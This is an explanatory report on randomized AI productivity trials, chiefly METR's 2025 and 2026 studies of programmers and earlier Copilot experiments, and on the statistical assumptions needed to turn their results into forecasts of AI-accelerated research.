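# From small AI productivity trials to forecasts of AI-accelerated research

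## What a productivity trial measures and what a forecast needs

An AI productivity trial is an experiment that compares how people work with and without an AI tool. Researchers randomly choose who may use the tool, or on which tasks, and then record how long the work takes or how good it is. They want to measure uplift, the factor by which access to AI raises a person's productivity compared with doing the same work without AI or with an older model. Researchers have run such trials in medicine, law, customer service, biosecurity and programming. Forecasters of AI progress look to the programming trials for evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research. Faster research would produce better AI, which could speed up the research further.

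A trial measures the average change in time on the tasks that happened to enter it, with one generation of tools, whereas a forecast needs the pace of AI research as a whole at a few leading companies, now and some years from now. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has produced numbers of both kinds. In a February update on its trials with open-source programmers, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for one group. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports a November estimate by METR that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR credited AI with much of the change. Both estimates could be correct, since they concern different people and tools and measure different things. Getting from the first kind of number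 to the second takes several assumptions that no trial tests.

### Why chance decides

A programming task would take some time T1 with AI and some time T0 without it. The programmer does the task only once, so nobody can observe both times, and the effect of AI on that task, T1 − T0, can never be known. But the average effect over many tasks can be estimated.

Suppose a programmer has ten easy tasks of one hour each and ten hard ones of five hours, and suppose AI makes no difference to any of them. If the programmer uses AI on the easy tasks only, the AI tasks average one hour and the rest average five. A naive comparison then shows an 80% saving that does not exist. Now let a coin decide for each task. Easy and hard tasks land in both groups in roughly equal proportion, both groups average about three hours, and the false saving disappears. The coin is unrelated to difficulty, to the programmer's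 mood, and to anything else that affects the time, including things no researcher thought to write down. So, apart from luck,

average of (T1 − T0) = average time of tasks with AI − average time of tasks without AI

and everything on the right-hand side is in the data.

A productivity trial needs a treatment that stays the same throughout and doesn't reach the comparison group. AI makes both conditions harder to meet. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run these experiments, and they described failures of both kinds. Companies update a model halfway through a study, and participants who are supposed to work without AI can open a chatbot in another window.

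Even a clean trial gives only an average effect. An average of zero could mean that AI did nothing, or that half the participants gained exactly as much as the other half lost. The average also depends on what the comparison group used. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), some participants used Anthropic's Fable 5 and the others used its older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours of human work to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. The resulting factor of 1.8 compares a newer model with an older one, so it doesn't measure the gain over working without AI.

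People are bad at estimating how much AI helps them, so asking them is less reliable than running a trial, though much easier. Participants in METR's early-2025 trial overestimated AI's effect on their task time by 40 percentage points on average, according to METR's later report on a survey of AI use (METR, 2026).

### What the interval covers

Another random assignment would have given a somewhat different estimate, so researchers report a range. If the trial were repeated many times, 95% of the resulting 95% confidence intervals would contain the true average. In its early-2025 trial, METR found that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. The later estimate was 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, so those data are consistent with anything from a large saving to a small loss.

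The level of confidence required is partly a convention. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a significance threshold of 0.005 for novel causal claims, ten times stricter than the customary 0.05. If METR's early-2025 interval is the usual 95% interval, the corresponding 99.5% interval would run from roughly 5% less time to 49% more and would no longer exclude zero.

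The interval accounts only for chance variation. In the later trial, between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Those are presumably the tasks where AI helps most, so METR thinks its estimate understates the saving. If the same developers had submitted ten thousand tasks and still held some back in the same way, the interval would have been very narrow but probably around the wrong number.

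### Less time and more speed

Much confusion comes from mixing up changes in time with changes in speed. Let r be the time a task takes with AI divided by the time it takes without. The change in time is r − 1. The ratio of speeds, measured in work per hour, is 1/r, so the change in speed is 1/r − 1. The two percentages differ, and the gap widens as the effect grows.

| Time ratio | Change in time | Speed factor | Change in speed |
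|---|---|---|---|
| 1.19 | 19% more | 0.84 | 16% less |
| 0.82 | 18% less | 1.22 | 22% more |
| 0.50 | 50% less | 2 | 100% more |
| 0.20 | 80% less | 5 | 400% more |
| 0.10 | 90% less | 10 | 900% more |

Sources sometimes use "speedup" for a change in time. METR's February update reports the later result as "a speedup of -18%", which belongs in the second column. Its interval, from 38% less time to 9% more, corresponds to speed factors from 1.61 to 0.92. Near the bottom of the table, small differences in time saved correspond to large differences in speed. For example, going from 80% to 90% less time doubles the speed factor.

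Averaging speedups causes a worse problem. Suppose someone has two one-hour tasks, and AI makes one ten times as fast but doesn't change the other. The mean of the two speed factors, 10 and 1, is 5.5. But the work now takes 66 minutes instead of 120, so the person finishes it only 1.8 times as fast. Analysts often average logarithms instead, which has the advantage that a time saving and the matching speedup have the same size and opposite signs (ln 0.82 is about −0.20, ln 1.22 about +0.20). In this example, that method gives a speed factor of 3.2, because it weights both tasks equally even though one now takes much less time. Anyone using a published speedup in a forecast first needs to know which average it is.

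### The work that AI research consists of

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four kinds of activity. Researchers come up with ideas and choose among them. They design experiments, which includes writing and debugging code and collecting data. They run the experiments, which for large ones involves spreading the job over many machines and watching for signs of failure. Then they analyze the results, which lead to new ideas. Running experiments takes computing power, so a researcher who writes the code for an experiment in half the time may still wait just as long for chips.

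A programming trial mainly measures AI's effect on coding, while a claim about the whole job covers much more. One example is the suggestion that AI had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, offers one reading of this suggestion, in which the company would be indifferent between its present situation and one where technical employees had no AI but did four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour that passed. The piece considers a gain of that size very unlikely.

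AI can also enter this work in two ways. When it assists, a person still does the job but finishes sooner, and the parts of the job that AI does not help with limit the gain. If half of a researcher's day is coding and coding becomes instantaneous, the same mix of work still takes half a day. When AI automates a task, it completes the task without a person. Human time on the task falls towards zero, and the time ratio is no longer informative, because it does not measure how good the output is or how many more such tasks the company could run at once. The supply of labor then depends on computing power instead of hiring, because a company can run as many copies of an automated researcher as its chips allow.

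In practice there is no sharp line between AI assisting research and automating it. Chan and colleagues describe a range from AI that generates hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that handle every stage, and they expect people to shift towards checking AI's work as it takes on more of the research. A trial that times people working with AI falls at the assisting end of this range. It is still relevant to forecasts of fast progress, because AI could accelerate research substantially well before full automation. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked this possibility.

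### Four links

Turning a trial result into a forecast requires extrapolating from the sample to the target setting, from task time to value, from one researcher to the whole laboratory, and from today's multiplier to a future one.

METR ran its trials on experienced open-source programmers working on their own projects. The forecast is about research staff at a leading AI company, who use that company's tools and work on its problems. The effect measured in the trials does not carry over to the research staff if the two groups differ in something that changes its size, such as practice with AI or the kind of code they write.

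The value of saved time depends on how people use it. People shift towards tasks that AI has made faster, including some that weren't worth doing before, so the time saved on the tasks they now choose can far exceed the gain in what they produce. METR (2026) analysed transcripts from seven of its own technical staff and estimated time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks they did with the coding agent Claude Code. The analyst believed the true productivity multiplier was substantially lower.

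Making researchers faster speeds up a laboratory only as far as everything else their research depends on keeps up. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI agents raised coding productivity, but code review became a bottleneck, so only part of the gain reached the firms' output. At an AI company, computing power is the more obvious constraint. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, guesses that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace of research.

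A present multiplier can predict a future one only if the effect of AI stays constant, or grows at a constant rate, from one generation of models to the next. The effect has not stayed constant so far. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 had. A trial measures how well users do with AI now. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that people conflate this with how well users would do after a few years of getting better at using it.

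Errors along the chain multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four links is uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The combined uncertainty is a factor of about 2.25 either way if the errors are independent, and about five if they are all in the same direction. METR's later interval extends a factor of about 1.3 to either side of its middle. If the links are this uncertain, better evidence about them would improve the forecast much more than a bigger trial would.

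### Who needs the answer

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that some economic models predict that automating AI research could compress many years of progress into months. AI developers have named this as a capability to monitor and prepare for, and have set thresholds for it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, though they agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. If a company underestimates how much AI is accelerating its research, its human reviewers may no longer be able to keep up with what its AI systems produce. Chan and colleagues point out that governments have to decide what companies must report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI research, and how to set regulatory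 thresholds that match the actual pace of progress.

The companies hold the best evidence on that pace, and outsiders see little of it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. An outside group can run a trial with paid programmers and publish all of it, which is a large part of why forecasters keep trying to use such trials to answer a question they were not designed for.

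## The METR trials of 2025 and 2026

METR has run three experiments of this kind. In the first two, programmers worked on tasks from their own projects, some with AI and some without. In the third, a pilot that METR published in November 2026, everyone had AI and only the model differed. METR had to rethink its design because, by late 2025, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

### Early 2025: tasks took longer with AI

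*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years and made 1,500 changes to the code. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had demanding standards for new contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

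Each developer listed work that the project needed, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split up anything likely to take more than two hours. For every task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed. If it was, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. If AI was forbidden, the developer could still use search engines, but not chatbots or AI autocomplete. Another developer usually reviewed the finished code, and the participant made any changes the reviewer wanted. Participants reported how long they worked before and after the review.

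METR fixed the list of tasks before the coin flip, which solved a problem with earlier field experiments. Those experiments counted lines of code or the number of changes that programmers submitted, and found gains of 14% to 51%. But AI can raise these counts without increasing useful work, because it may write wordier code or lead people to split one change into several. Laboratory experiments with a set task avoid this problem but are less realistic. Peng and colleagues, for example, found a 56% speedup when programmers wrote a very basic web server, a task similar to much of what AI models have seen in training. In METR's trial, the tasks were real, AI couldn't increase their number, and reviewers held the code to the project's usual standard whether or not AI had helped to write it.

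The tasks ranged from minutes to hours, so a simple comparison of averages would have been very noisy. Becker and colleagues therefore fitted a model to the logarithm of the time, using the forecasts as a measure of difficulty. In outline, a model of this sort is

ln(time) = a + b × AI + c × ln(forecast) + error

where AI is 1 if the coin allowed it and 0 otherwise. The time ratio is then e^b. The coin is unrelated to the forecast, so including the forecast doesn't change what b measures, but it removes much of the noise. If forecasts accounted for half of the variance in log time, for instance, the confidence interval would be about 30% narrower.

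The 246 tasks took two hours on average, and allowing AI made them take 19% longer, with an interval from 2% to 39%.

The trial randomly assigned only whether developers were allowed to use AI on each task. Developers who cared only about time and always knew when AI would help could skip it on the other tasks, so having the choice would never make them slower on average. The developers must therefore have misjudged when AI would help, or accepted slower work because AI made it more pleasant. If they didn't use AI on some of the tasks where it was allowed, the slowdown on the tasks where they did use it was larger than 19%.

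### Twenty-one possible explanations

Because the slowdown was unexpected, Becker and colleagues looked for its causes. They listed 21 features of the setting and the experiment that might have caused it. Some were ways AI could have wasted time directly, and some were possible artifacts of the experiment. Others would have made these developers unusually fast without AI, or made AI unusually weak on their projects. The list included project size, quality standards, and the developers' experience with AI tools. To assess these features, the researchers used interviews, surveys, project records and comparisons between subsets of the data. They also labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, 29% of all the working time, in steps of about ten seconds.

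The researchers found evidence that five of the features contributed to the slowdown and evidence that six did not. The evidence on the other ten was mixed, unclear or absent. The slowdown persisted across a wide range of changes to the analysis, and the researchers concluded that the design of the experiment was unlikely to be its main cause, though they couldn't rule out some influence.

A trial of this size should be expected to leave about ten candidates unresolved. To test whether a feature matters, an analyst can split the tasks by that feature and compare the effect of AI in the two halves. The interval for the whole trial implies a standard error of about 0.08 on the logarithmic scale, so each half has a standard error of about 0.11, and the difference between the halves has one of about 0.16. The time ratios in the two halves would have to differ by a factor of about 1.36 to reach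 the usual 95% standard. If AI had no effect on task times in one half and increased them by 30% in the other, the trial would probably not detect the difference.

Becker and colleagues say that many of the features that did seem to contribute are specific to this setting. They warn against concluding that AI was useless for programming in general, or that later models, better prompting or special training would fail to help these developers. The participants may also have had much less practice with AI than staff at an AI company. Only 44% had used Cursor before, although nearly all had used chatbots, and METR gave everyone basic training in Cursor.

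Another weakness is that participants recorded their own hours. They knew which tasks they were doing with AI, and they expected AI to save time. If that expectation affected their records, it most likely made the AI tasks look shorter than they were, so the true slowdown would have been larger. The trial also excluded tasks longer than two hours, so it provides little evidence about them.

### Felt speed and measured speed

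No group that METR asked for a forecast came close on average. The outside experts' forecasts were further off than the developers', even though the experts had detailed information about the design, the projects and the participants' experience with AI.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | 39% less | 1.64 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 1.61 |
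| Developers' forecast before the work | 24% less | 1.32 |
| Developers' belief after the work | 20% less | 1.25 |
| Measured result | 19% more | 0.84 |

The fourth row is the most troubling for anyone who relies on surveys. After completing about 15 tasks each on average, the developers still believed that AI had saved them a fifth of their time. Their estimate had changed by only four percentage points.

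Developers may misjudge AI's effect on their speed because they do each task only once, with AI or without, and have to imagine the other case. An agent that writes 200 lines in a minute gives a vivid impression of speed, but the twenty minutes the developer then spends checking and repairing those lines may feel like part of the job. Time may also seem to pass faster when the work takes less effort. The trial measured the error, but these explanations of it are conjecture.

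The trial gives good reason to distrust self-reported speedups, but it doesn't provide a reliable way to correct them. The developers felt that they were working at 1.25 times their usual speed, but their actual speed was 0.84 times the usual, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing other people's self-reports by 1.5 would turn a reported doubling of speed into a gain of about a third. But this correction comes from 16 people using the tools of early 2025, and there is no reason to expect the same error from people who use AI all day or whose agents work unattended. METR's later survey asked about speed and value separately, which makes the answers clearer, but respondents still had to imagine how they would have worked without AI.

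### Late 2025: a small saving and a doubtful one

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more people. The following February, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results and their reasons for distrusting them in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

The basic design was the same. Developers described each task they planned to do, METR randomized it, and the developers recorded how long it took. METR had data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, across 143 code repositories. Ten of the developers had been in the first trial. The other 47 came from a more diverse set of projects, some of them smaller, newer and less mature. METR now paid $50 an hour, a third of the earlier rate.

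The 18% saving comes from the ten returning developers, and its interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include zero.

The new group's estimated gain was smaller, even though its projects were smaller and newer, which should leave AI less to misunderstand. This difference is weak evidence that AI helped the groups unequally. Judging by the two intervals, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time even if AI helped both equally.

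The change from 19% more time in the first trial to 18% less among the returning developers is not a reliable measure of AI's progress over those months. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it bases that belief on conversations with participants and calls the trial data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The conversations are not strong evidence of the size either, because the first trial showed how inaccurate developers' impressions can be.

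### How the control group disappeared

Randomization makes a comparison fair among the tasks that are randomized, but it cannot correct for people who never join the trial or tasks that participants never submit. In the second trial, both kinds of absence probably depended on how much AI helped.

During 2025, developers adopted agentic tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which carry out long sequences of steps on their own. A growing number told METR that they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, even for pay and on tasks they chose themselves. One participant in the first trial felt "torn" about returning, because they wanted to help but enjoyed using AI too much. Another developer compared working by hand to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Those who refused presumably expected to lose the most time by working without AI. If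 their expectations were even roughly right, the trial lost the developers who saved the most time with AI, and the average saving among those who stayed was too low an estimate for developers as a whole.

The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Because METR paid by the hour, a developer who worked more slowly without AI earned more for the same task. Refusing therefore makes sense only if the developer values their time above the hourly rate or dislikes the work too much to do it for that rate, and both are more likely at lower pay. METR believes the refusals were mainly due to higher expectations of AI, and that pay likely contributed. Expectations and pay both changed between the trials, so the data can't separate their effects.

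Even among the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Leaving out a single task like that can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks on which AI has no effect, plus one that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. All eleven take 40 hours by hand and 22 with AI, a saving of 45%. If the developer submits only the ten, the trial will show no saving. Averaging the logarithms of the times would give a saving of 19% on all eleven, so the size of the bias depends on which average the forecaster cares about.

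METR argues that the selection seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. The 30% to 50% is a share of developers, though, and doesn't measure how many tasks they withheld. The next table shows possible savings on all tasks together, computed as an average of logarithms. It assumes that the returning developers' 18% is correct for the tasks they submitted and that they withheld some share of their tasks.

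| Share of tasks withheld | If AI halves their time | If AI saves 80% | If AI saves 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% saved overall | 29% | 34% |
| 20% | 26% | 38% | 46% |
| 30% | 29% | 46% | 56% |

If developers withheld a fifth of their tasks and AI would have cut the time spent on those by 80%, they would be working about 1.6 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.2 times in the trial. Only the most extreme entry in the table gives a speed factor above two. Task selection can hide a sizable effect, but it could hide an enormous one only if developers withheld a large part of their work. These figures exclude developers who refused to take part at all. METR suspects that this group includes the most active users of AI, whose productivity is perhaps the most relevant to an AI company.

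The problem gets worse as AI improves. If developers withhold every task on which AI would save more than half the time, the trial can never measure a saving above 50%. For example, if the savings on different tasks are spread evenly between zero and 50%, the trial correctly finds an average of 25%. If a better model then spreads the savings evenly between zero and 90%, the true average rises to 45%, but the trial still finds 25% because developers withhold the tasks with savings above 50%. A series of such trials would suggest that the time savings had levelled off while they were still growing.

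### Unfinished tasks and overlapping agents

METR judged several other problems to be less severe, and their direction is less certain.

Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers mostly gave up on tasks that were going badly, the longest times would be missing from the control group. Its average would then be too low, and AI would appear to save less time than it does. The developers' forecasts help correct this bias only if they anticipated the difficulty. If developers abandoned tasks for reasons unrelated to length, the trial lost precision but the estimate stayed about right.

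Timekeeping had become harder too. A developer using an agent often starts it on one task and works on something else until it has finished. If the agent runs for an hour and needs 15 minutes of attention, on a task that would take an hour by hand, the developer could record the full hour and report no saving, or record only the 15 minutes and report a saving of 75%. Neither record is clearly dishonest, but for a forecast of research output the 15 minutes is closer to the right number, provided that the developer did something useful in the other 45. Interruptions also slow people down, and a developer who ignores this will report too large a saving. METR regards the recorded times of developers who ran several agents at once as unreliable, and they could be too high or too low.

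Some developers also said that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions. They might write more tests or documentation in one, or be less satisfied with the code. The time saved understates the benefit of AI if it led to more thorough work, and overstates it if it led to code that somebody has to clean up later. Some developers had also begun to choose tasks that suit AI, so the hours saved in the trial may no longer correspond to a gain in the value of their work.

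METR considers its estimate a likely lower bound on AI's true effect on these developers' productivity. It argues that the two most serious problems, missing people and missing tasks, both make the measured saving too small, while the problems that could make it too large appear less serious. That is reasonable, but it depends on developers knowing where AI helps them most. In the first trial, their expectations were far too optimistic on average. If they were also wrong about which tasks gained the most, withholding the tasks they most wanted to use AI for would hardly bias the result.

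Developers could misjudge the average time AI saves and still rank tasks correctly. A developer who expects savings of 30% on one task and 80% on another, but actually gets −10% and 50%, has badly misjudged both but would still withhold the one where AI helps more. Analysts can test this using the forecasts developers gave for each task in the first trial. In extreme cases, such as two hours with AI against 20 without, the developer is probably right that AI saves time.

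The estimated 18% saving has a wide interval, so the true saving could be smaller even if METR is right about the direction of the bias. A method that underestimates the saving on average can still overestimate it in a particular sample. With only ten returning developers, the true saving on the tasks they submitted could easily be 5%.

Trials that take away programmers' AI could, however, overstate how much AI has accelerated research since 2022, because programmers who have used AI every day for a year may have become slower at working by hand. If so, such a trial would find a larger time saving than a comparison with the programmers of 2022. The trial's comparison is still the right one for estimating what would happen if AI disappeared tomorrow.

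### One model against another

METR's November 2026 pilot avoided the problem of a missing control group by comparing two AI models instead of using one. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and asked them all to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on new data, so the task was a small piece of real AI engineering. Each participant had eight hours of active human time.

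The experiment avoids several of the problems of late 2025. Nobody has to work without AI, so its heaviest users have much less reason to decline to take part. METR chose the task, so participants couldn't withhold the ones that suit AI. The outcome is a script's running time, which anyone can measure the same way for both groups. The limit applied to active human time, so hours in which an agent worked alone didn't have to count as human labor.

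METR's factor of 1.8 compares the times taken to reach the same performance, about 4.4 hours against eight. It does not measure how much better the Fable 5 group's scripts were at the end, which can be a very different figure because optimization usually gets harder as the easy improvements run out. Suppose each doubling of the hours cuts the script's running time by another 10%. Then working 1.8 times as fast for eight hours produces a script that is only about 9% faster. The same result could correctly be reported as an 80% gain in working speed or a 9% gain in script speed.

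The factor may also depend on the level at which one compares, so a factor measured at eight hours may not hold earlier or later. If Fable 5 finds all the obvious improvements in the first half hour and then makes progress no faster than Opus 4.6, the ratio starts very large and shrinks towards one. If Fable 5 can find improvements that Opus 4.6 never would, the ratio grows without limit, because the group using the older model never catches up.

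The meaning of the human hours depends on what each model can do alone. If Fable 5 would have reached the same performance without human help, the task did not require 4.4 hours of human work, and the experiment mostly compared two AI systems. If the people contributed the decisive ideas, the factor describes how much faster human researchers became. These cases have different implications for a company with plenty of computing power and few researchers.

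The gain from Fable 5 over no AI is a product of two factors:

(Fable 5 vs. no AI) = (Fable 5 vs. Opus 4.6) × (Opus 4.6 vs. no AI)

The pilot estimates only the first of the two factors. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.2 times as fast on this task as working by hand, the product is about 2.2. If it made them three times as fast, the product is 5.4. The product is valid only if both factors refer to the same task, the same kind of people and the same level of performance. The late-2025 estimate of about 1.2 therefore can't serve as the second factor, because it came from maintainers fixing their own open-source projects with earlier tools.

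Some forecasts don't require the second factor. Estimating how much a new generation of models changes the pace of work takes only the ratio between generations, and researchers could measure it by repeating experiments of this kind for years after all programmers have stopped working without AI. However, errors would accumulate as the comparisons were chained together. If each comparison were uncertain by a factor of 1.3 either way, a chain of four independent comparisons would be uncertain by a factor of about 1.7.

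The larger limitation is that the pilot tested only one task. More participants would make the estimate for that task more precise, but would not show how Fable 5's advantage varies across tasks. Making a script faster also suits AI well, because the goal is clear, each attempt gets a score within a reasonable time, and AI developers can easily train models on similar problems. Deciding which experiment is worth running has none of these features. METR published the pilot as a research note, a format for unpolished work that gets less review than its papers and need not reflect the views of METR as a whole.

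### Which design fixes which problem

In its February update, METR listed six ways to continue studying productivity. Each would fix some of the problems that arose in late 2025 but has a drawback.

| Design | What it would fix | What it would leave or make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | Refusals and unfinished control tasks | Little evidence about long projects |
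| Data on ordinary AI use | Missing heavy users and missing tasks | No random comparison with work done without AI |
| Careful questionnaires, with records of time use | Missing developers, who may answer questions even if they refuse a trial | People misjudge how much AI helps |
| One fixed task for everybody | Withheld tasks | Less realistic work, and few tasks |
| Tests of agents working alone | No need for people to work without AI | Measures what AI can do, not how much it helps a person |
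| Randomizing people instead of tasks | Withheld and unfinished tasks | More refusals and less precision |

Higher pay is the most direct remedy, since it addresses the reason people stay away. But it would be expensive, and the pay needed would rise as AI improved, because a developer who works five times as fast with AI gives up far more by working without it than one who works 20% faster.

Data on ordinary use are plentiful. METR estimated in February that Claude Code wrote about 4% of the changes on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and its transcript study examined 5,305 Claude Code sessions of its own technical staff. Such records include the enthusiasts missing from the trial. But they show only how long people spent working with AI, so analysts have to estimate how long the same work would have taken without it, which a control group would measure.

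Tests of agents on their own have a different weakness. Unlike human trials, they don't count the time a person would spend finding and fixing the agent's mistakes. In a March 2026 study, METR looked at code that recent agents had written for a popular programming benchmark. The code had passed the benchmark's automatic tests, but the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of it.

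A trial needs many more hours of work to reach the same precision if it randomizes people instead of tasks. In METR's first two trials, each developer did some tasks with AI and some without, so a fast programmer lowered the times in both groups and the difference mostly cancelled out. This is impossible when everyone does the same task, because nobody can do it twice without remembering the first attempt. Each person must then be in only one group, and differences between people add noise to the estimate. Suppose that people's speeds on a task typically differ from the middle by a factor of about 1.6 (a standard deviation of 0.5 in logarithms). Estimating the effect of AI to within a factor of 1.25 either way would then take about 39 people in each group. At eight hours each, that is 624 hours of skilled work for one task and one pair of models. METR's first trial measured its effect more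 precisely with about 490 hours.

Reusing tasks would lower the cost of repeating such experiments. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists shared libraries of standard tasks and testing systems that track versions among the solutions it collected from people who run these trials. With these, a group could run the same tasks for each new model and compare the results across years. But once a task's solution is public, later models may have seen it in training, and part of any apparent gain in speed would then come from memory. A library would therefore need new tasks regularly, with enough overlap between old and new to connect one year's results to the next.

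## How much the effect varies between people, tasks and studies

METR's figures are averages, but some developers gained more than others, some tasks suited AI better, and the same trial at another company would have given a different average. Statisticians call this real variation heterogeneity, to distinguish it from the sampling noise that makes even identical trials give different results. Heterogeneity limits how well any trial's result predicts the effect in a new setting. If the effect of AI typically differs between settings by a factor of 1.3, forecasters should expect an error at least that large when they apply one setting's result to another, even if the trial had a million participants.

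### Developers and tasks in METR's data

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used data METR released from the trial to examine how the effect of AI varied. AI cut task time by 6% over the whole sample. It cut time by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others.

This is weak evidence that developers know roughly which tasks gain most, as METR's lower-bound argument requires. TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference, and gave no margins of error. AI can save an hour only on a task that would take longer than an hour without it, so the comparison also separates long tasks from short ones, and AI may help more with long tasks. The developers were still too optimistic, because a 12% saving amounts to an hour only if the task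 takes more than eight hours.

Differences between developers are harder to measure, because each developer did only about 14 tasks, roughly half of them with AI. Suppose that AI makes no difference to anyone and that comparable tasks vary in length by a factor of about 1.8 (a standard deviation of 0.6 in logarithms). About six of the 57 developers would still appear to work at least 1.5 times as fast with AI, purely by chance. The best raw result for any one developer would therefore mostly reflect luck.

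An analyst could avoid this by giving everyone the group average, but that assumes away the differences in question. Partial pooling is a compromise. It moves each developer's result towards the group average, and moves it further when there is less data on that developer. On the logarithmic scale,

developer's estimate = w × own result + (1 − w) × group average

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across developers and s is the standard error of this developer's own result. If developers really differ a lot, or if there is plenty of data on one of them, w is close to one and the developer's own result counts for nearly everything.

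For example, suppose that AI cuts task time by 7% on average, τ is 0.2, and two developers both appear to take half as long with AI. One did 10 tasks and the other did 60. With the same noise as before, w is 0.22 for the first developer and 0.63 for the second, so partial pooling estimates their time savings at 19% and 37%.

TFD fitted a model of this type, called a linear mixed-effects model, which estimates the average, the spread and the individual effects together. The average time saving was 7%, and the developer who gained most saved 25%, which means working 1.33 times as fast. Some developers may gain more than this, because the model includes no one who refused to take part, and because partially pooled estimates are less spread out than the true effects. The method pulls extreme results inwards whether or not luck produced them. As a rough adjustment, TFD assumed that half of the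 tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled those who gained most, which gave a saving of 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to lean towards a large effect and does not present 20% as a best guess.

### From a toy web server to company code

The most repeated number about AI and programming, a 56% saving in time, comes from a five-week experiment in May and June 2022. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes how 95 freelance programmers, mostly from India and Pakistan, were hired to write a toy web server in JavaScript. A random 45 of them could use GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types. The pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour down to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. Among those who finished, 35 in each group, the average time was 71 minutes with Copilot and 161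 without it. The confidence interval for the saving runs from 21% to 89%, which means working about 1.3 to 9 times as fast.

The participants underestimated how much Copilot raised their productivity, putting the gain at 35%. The developers in METR's first trial overestimated the effect of AI, so even the direction of the error in self-reports varies between settings.

According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, every later study of a broader population found a smaller effect than the first study. The review says the largest field experiment "roughly halved" the effect, but this compares a change in time with a change in output. The first study's 56% reduction in time means working 2.26 times as fast, a gain of 126% in output. The field experiment found a gain of 26%, about a fifth as large.

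That experiment was three separate experiments, which *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzed together. Microsoft offered Copilot to a random half of 1,746 developers in September 2022. The consulting firm Accenture did the same with 320 developers in July 2023, and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave it to 3,054 developers in random order that autumn. The outcome was the number of pull requests (finished changes submitted for inclusion in a project) that each developer completed per week.

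Many developers ignored the offer, and at Microsoft only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks. Cui and colleagues therefore scaled up the difference in output between the groups according to the difference in adoption, to estimate the effect on developers whom the offer persuaded to try Copilot. They estimated that these developers completed 27% more pull requests at Microsoft, 18% more at Accenture, 54% more at the manufacturer, and 26% more across all three combined. Scaling up the effect also scales up the noise, so the standard errors for the three companies are large, at 13, 19 and 43 percentage points respectively.

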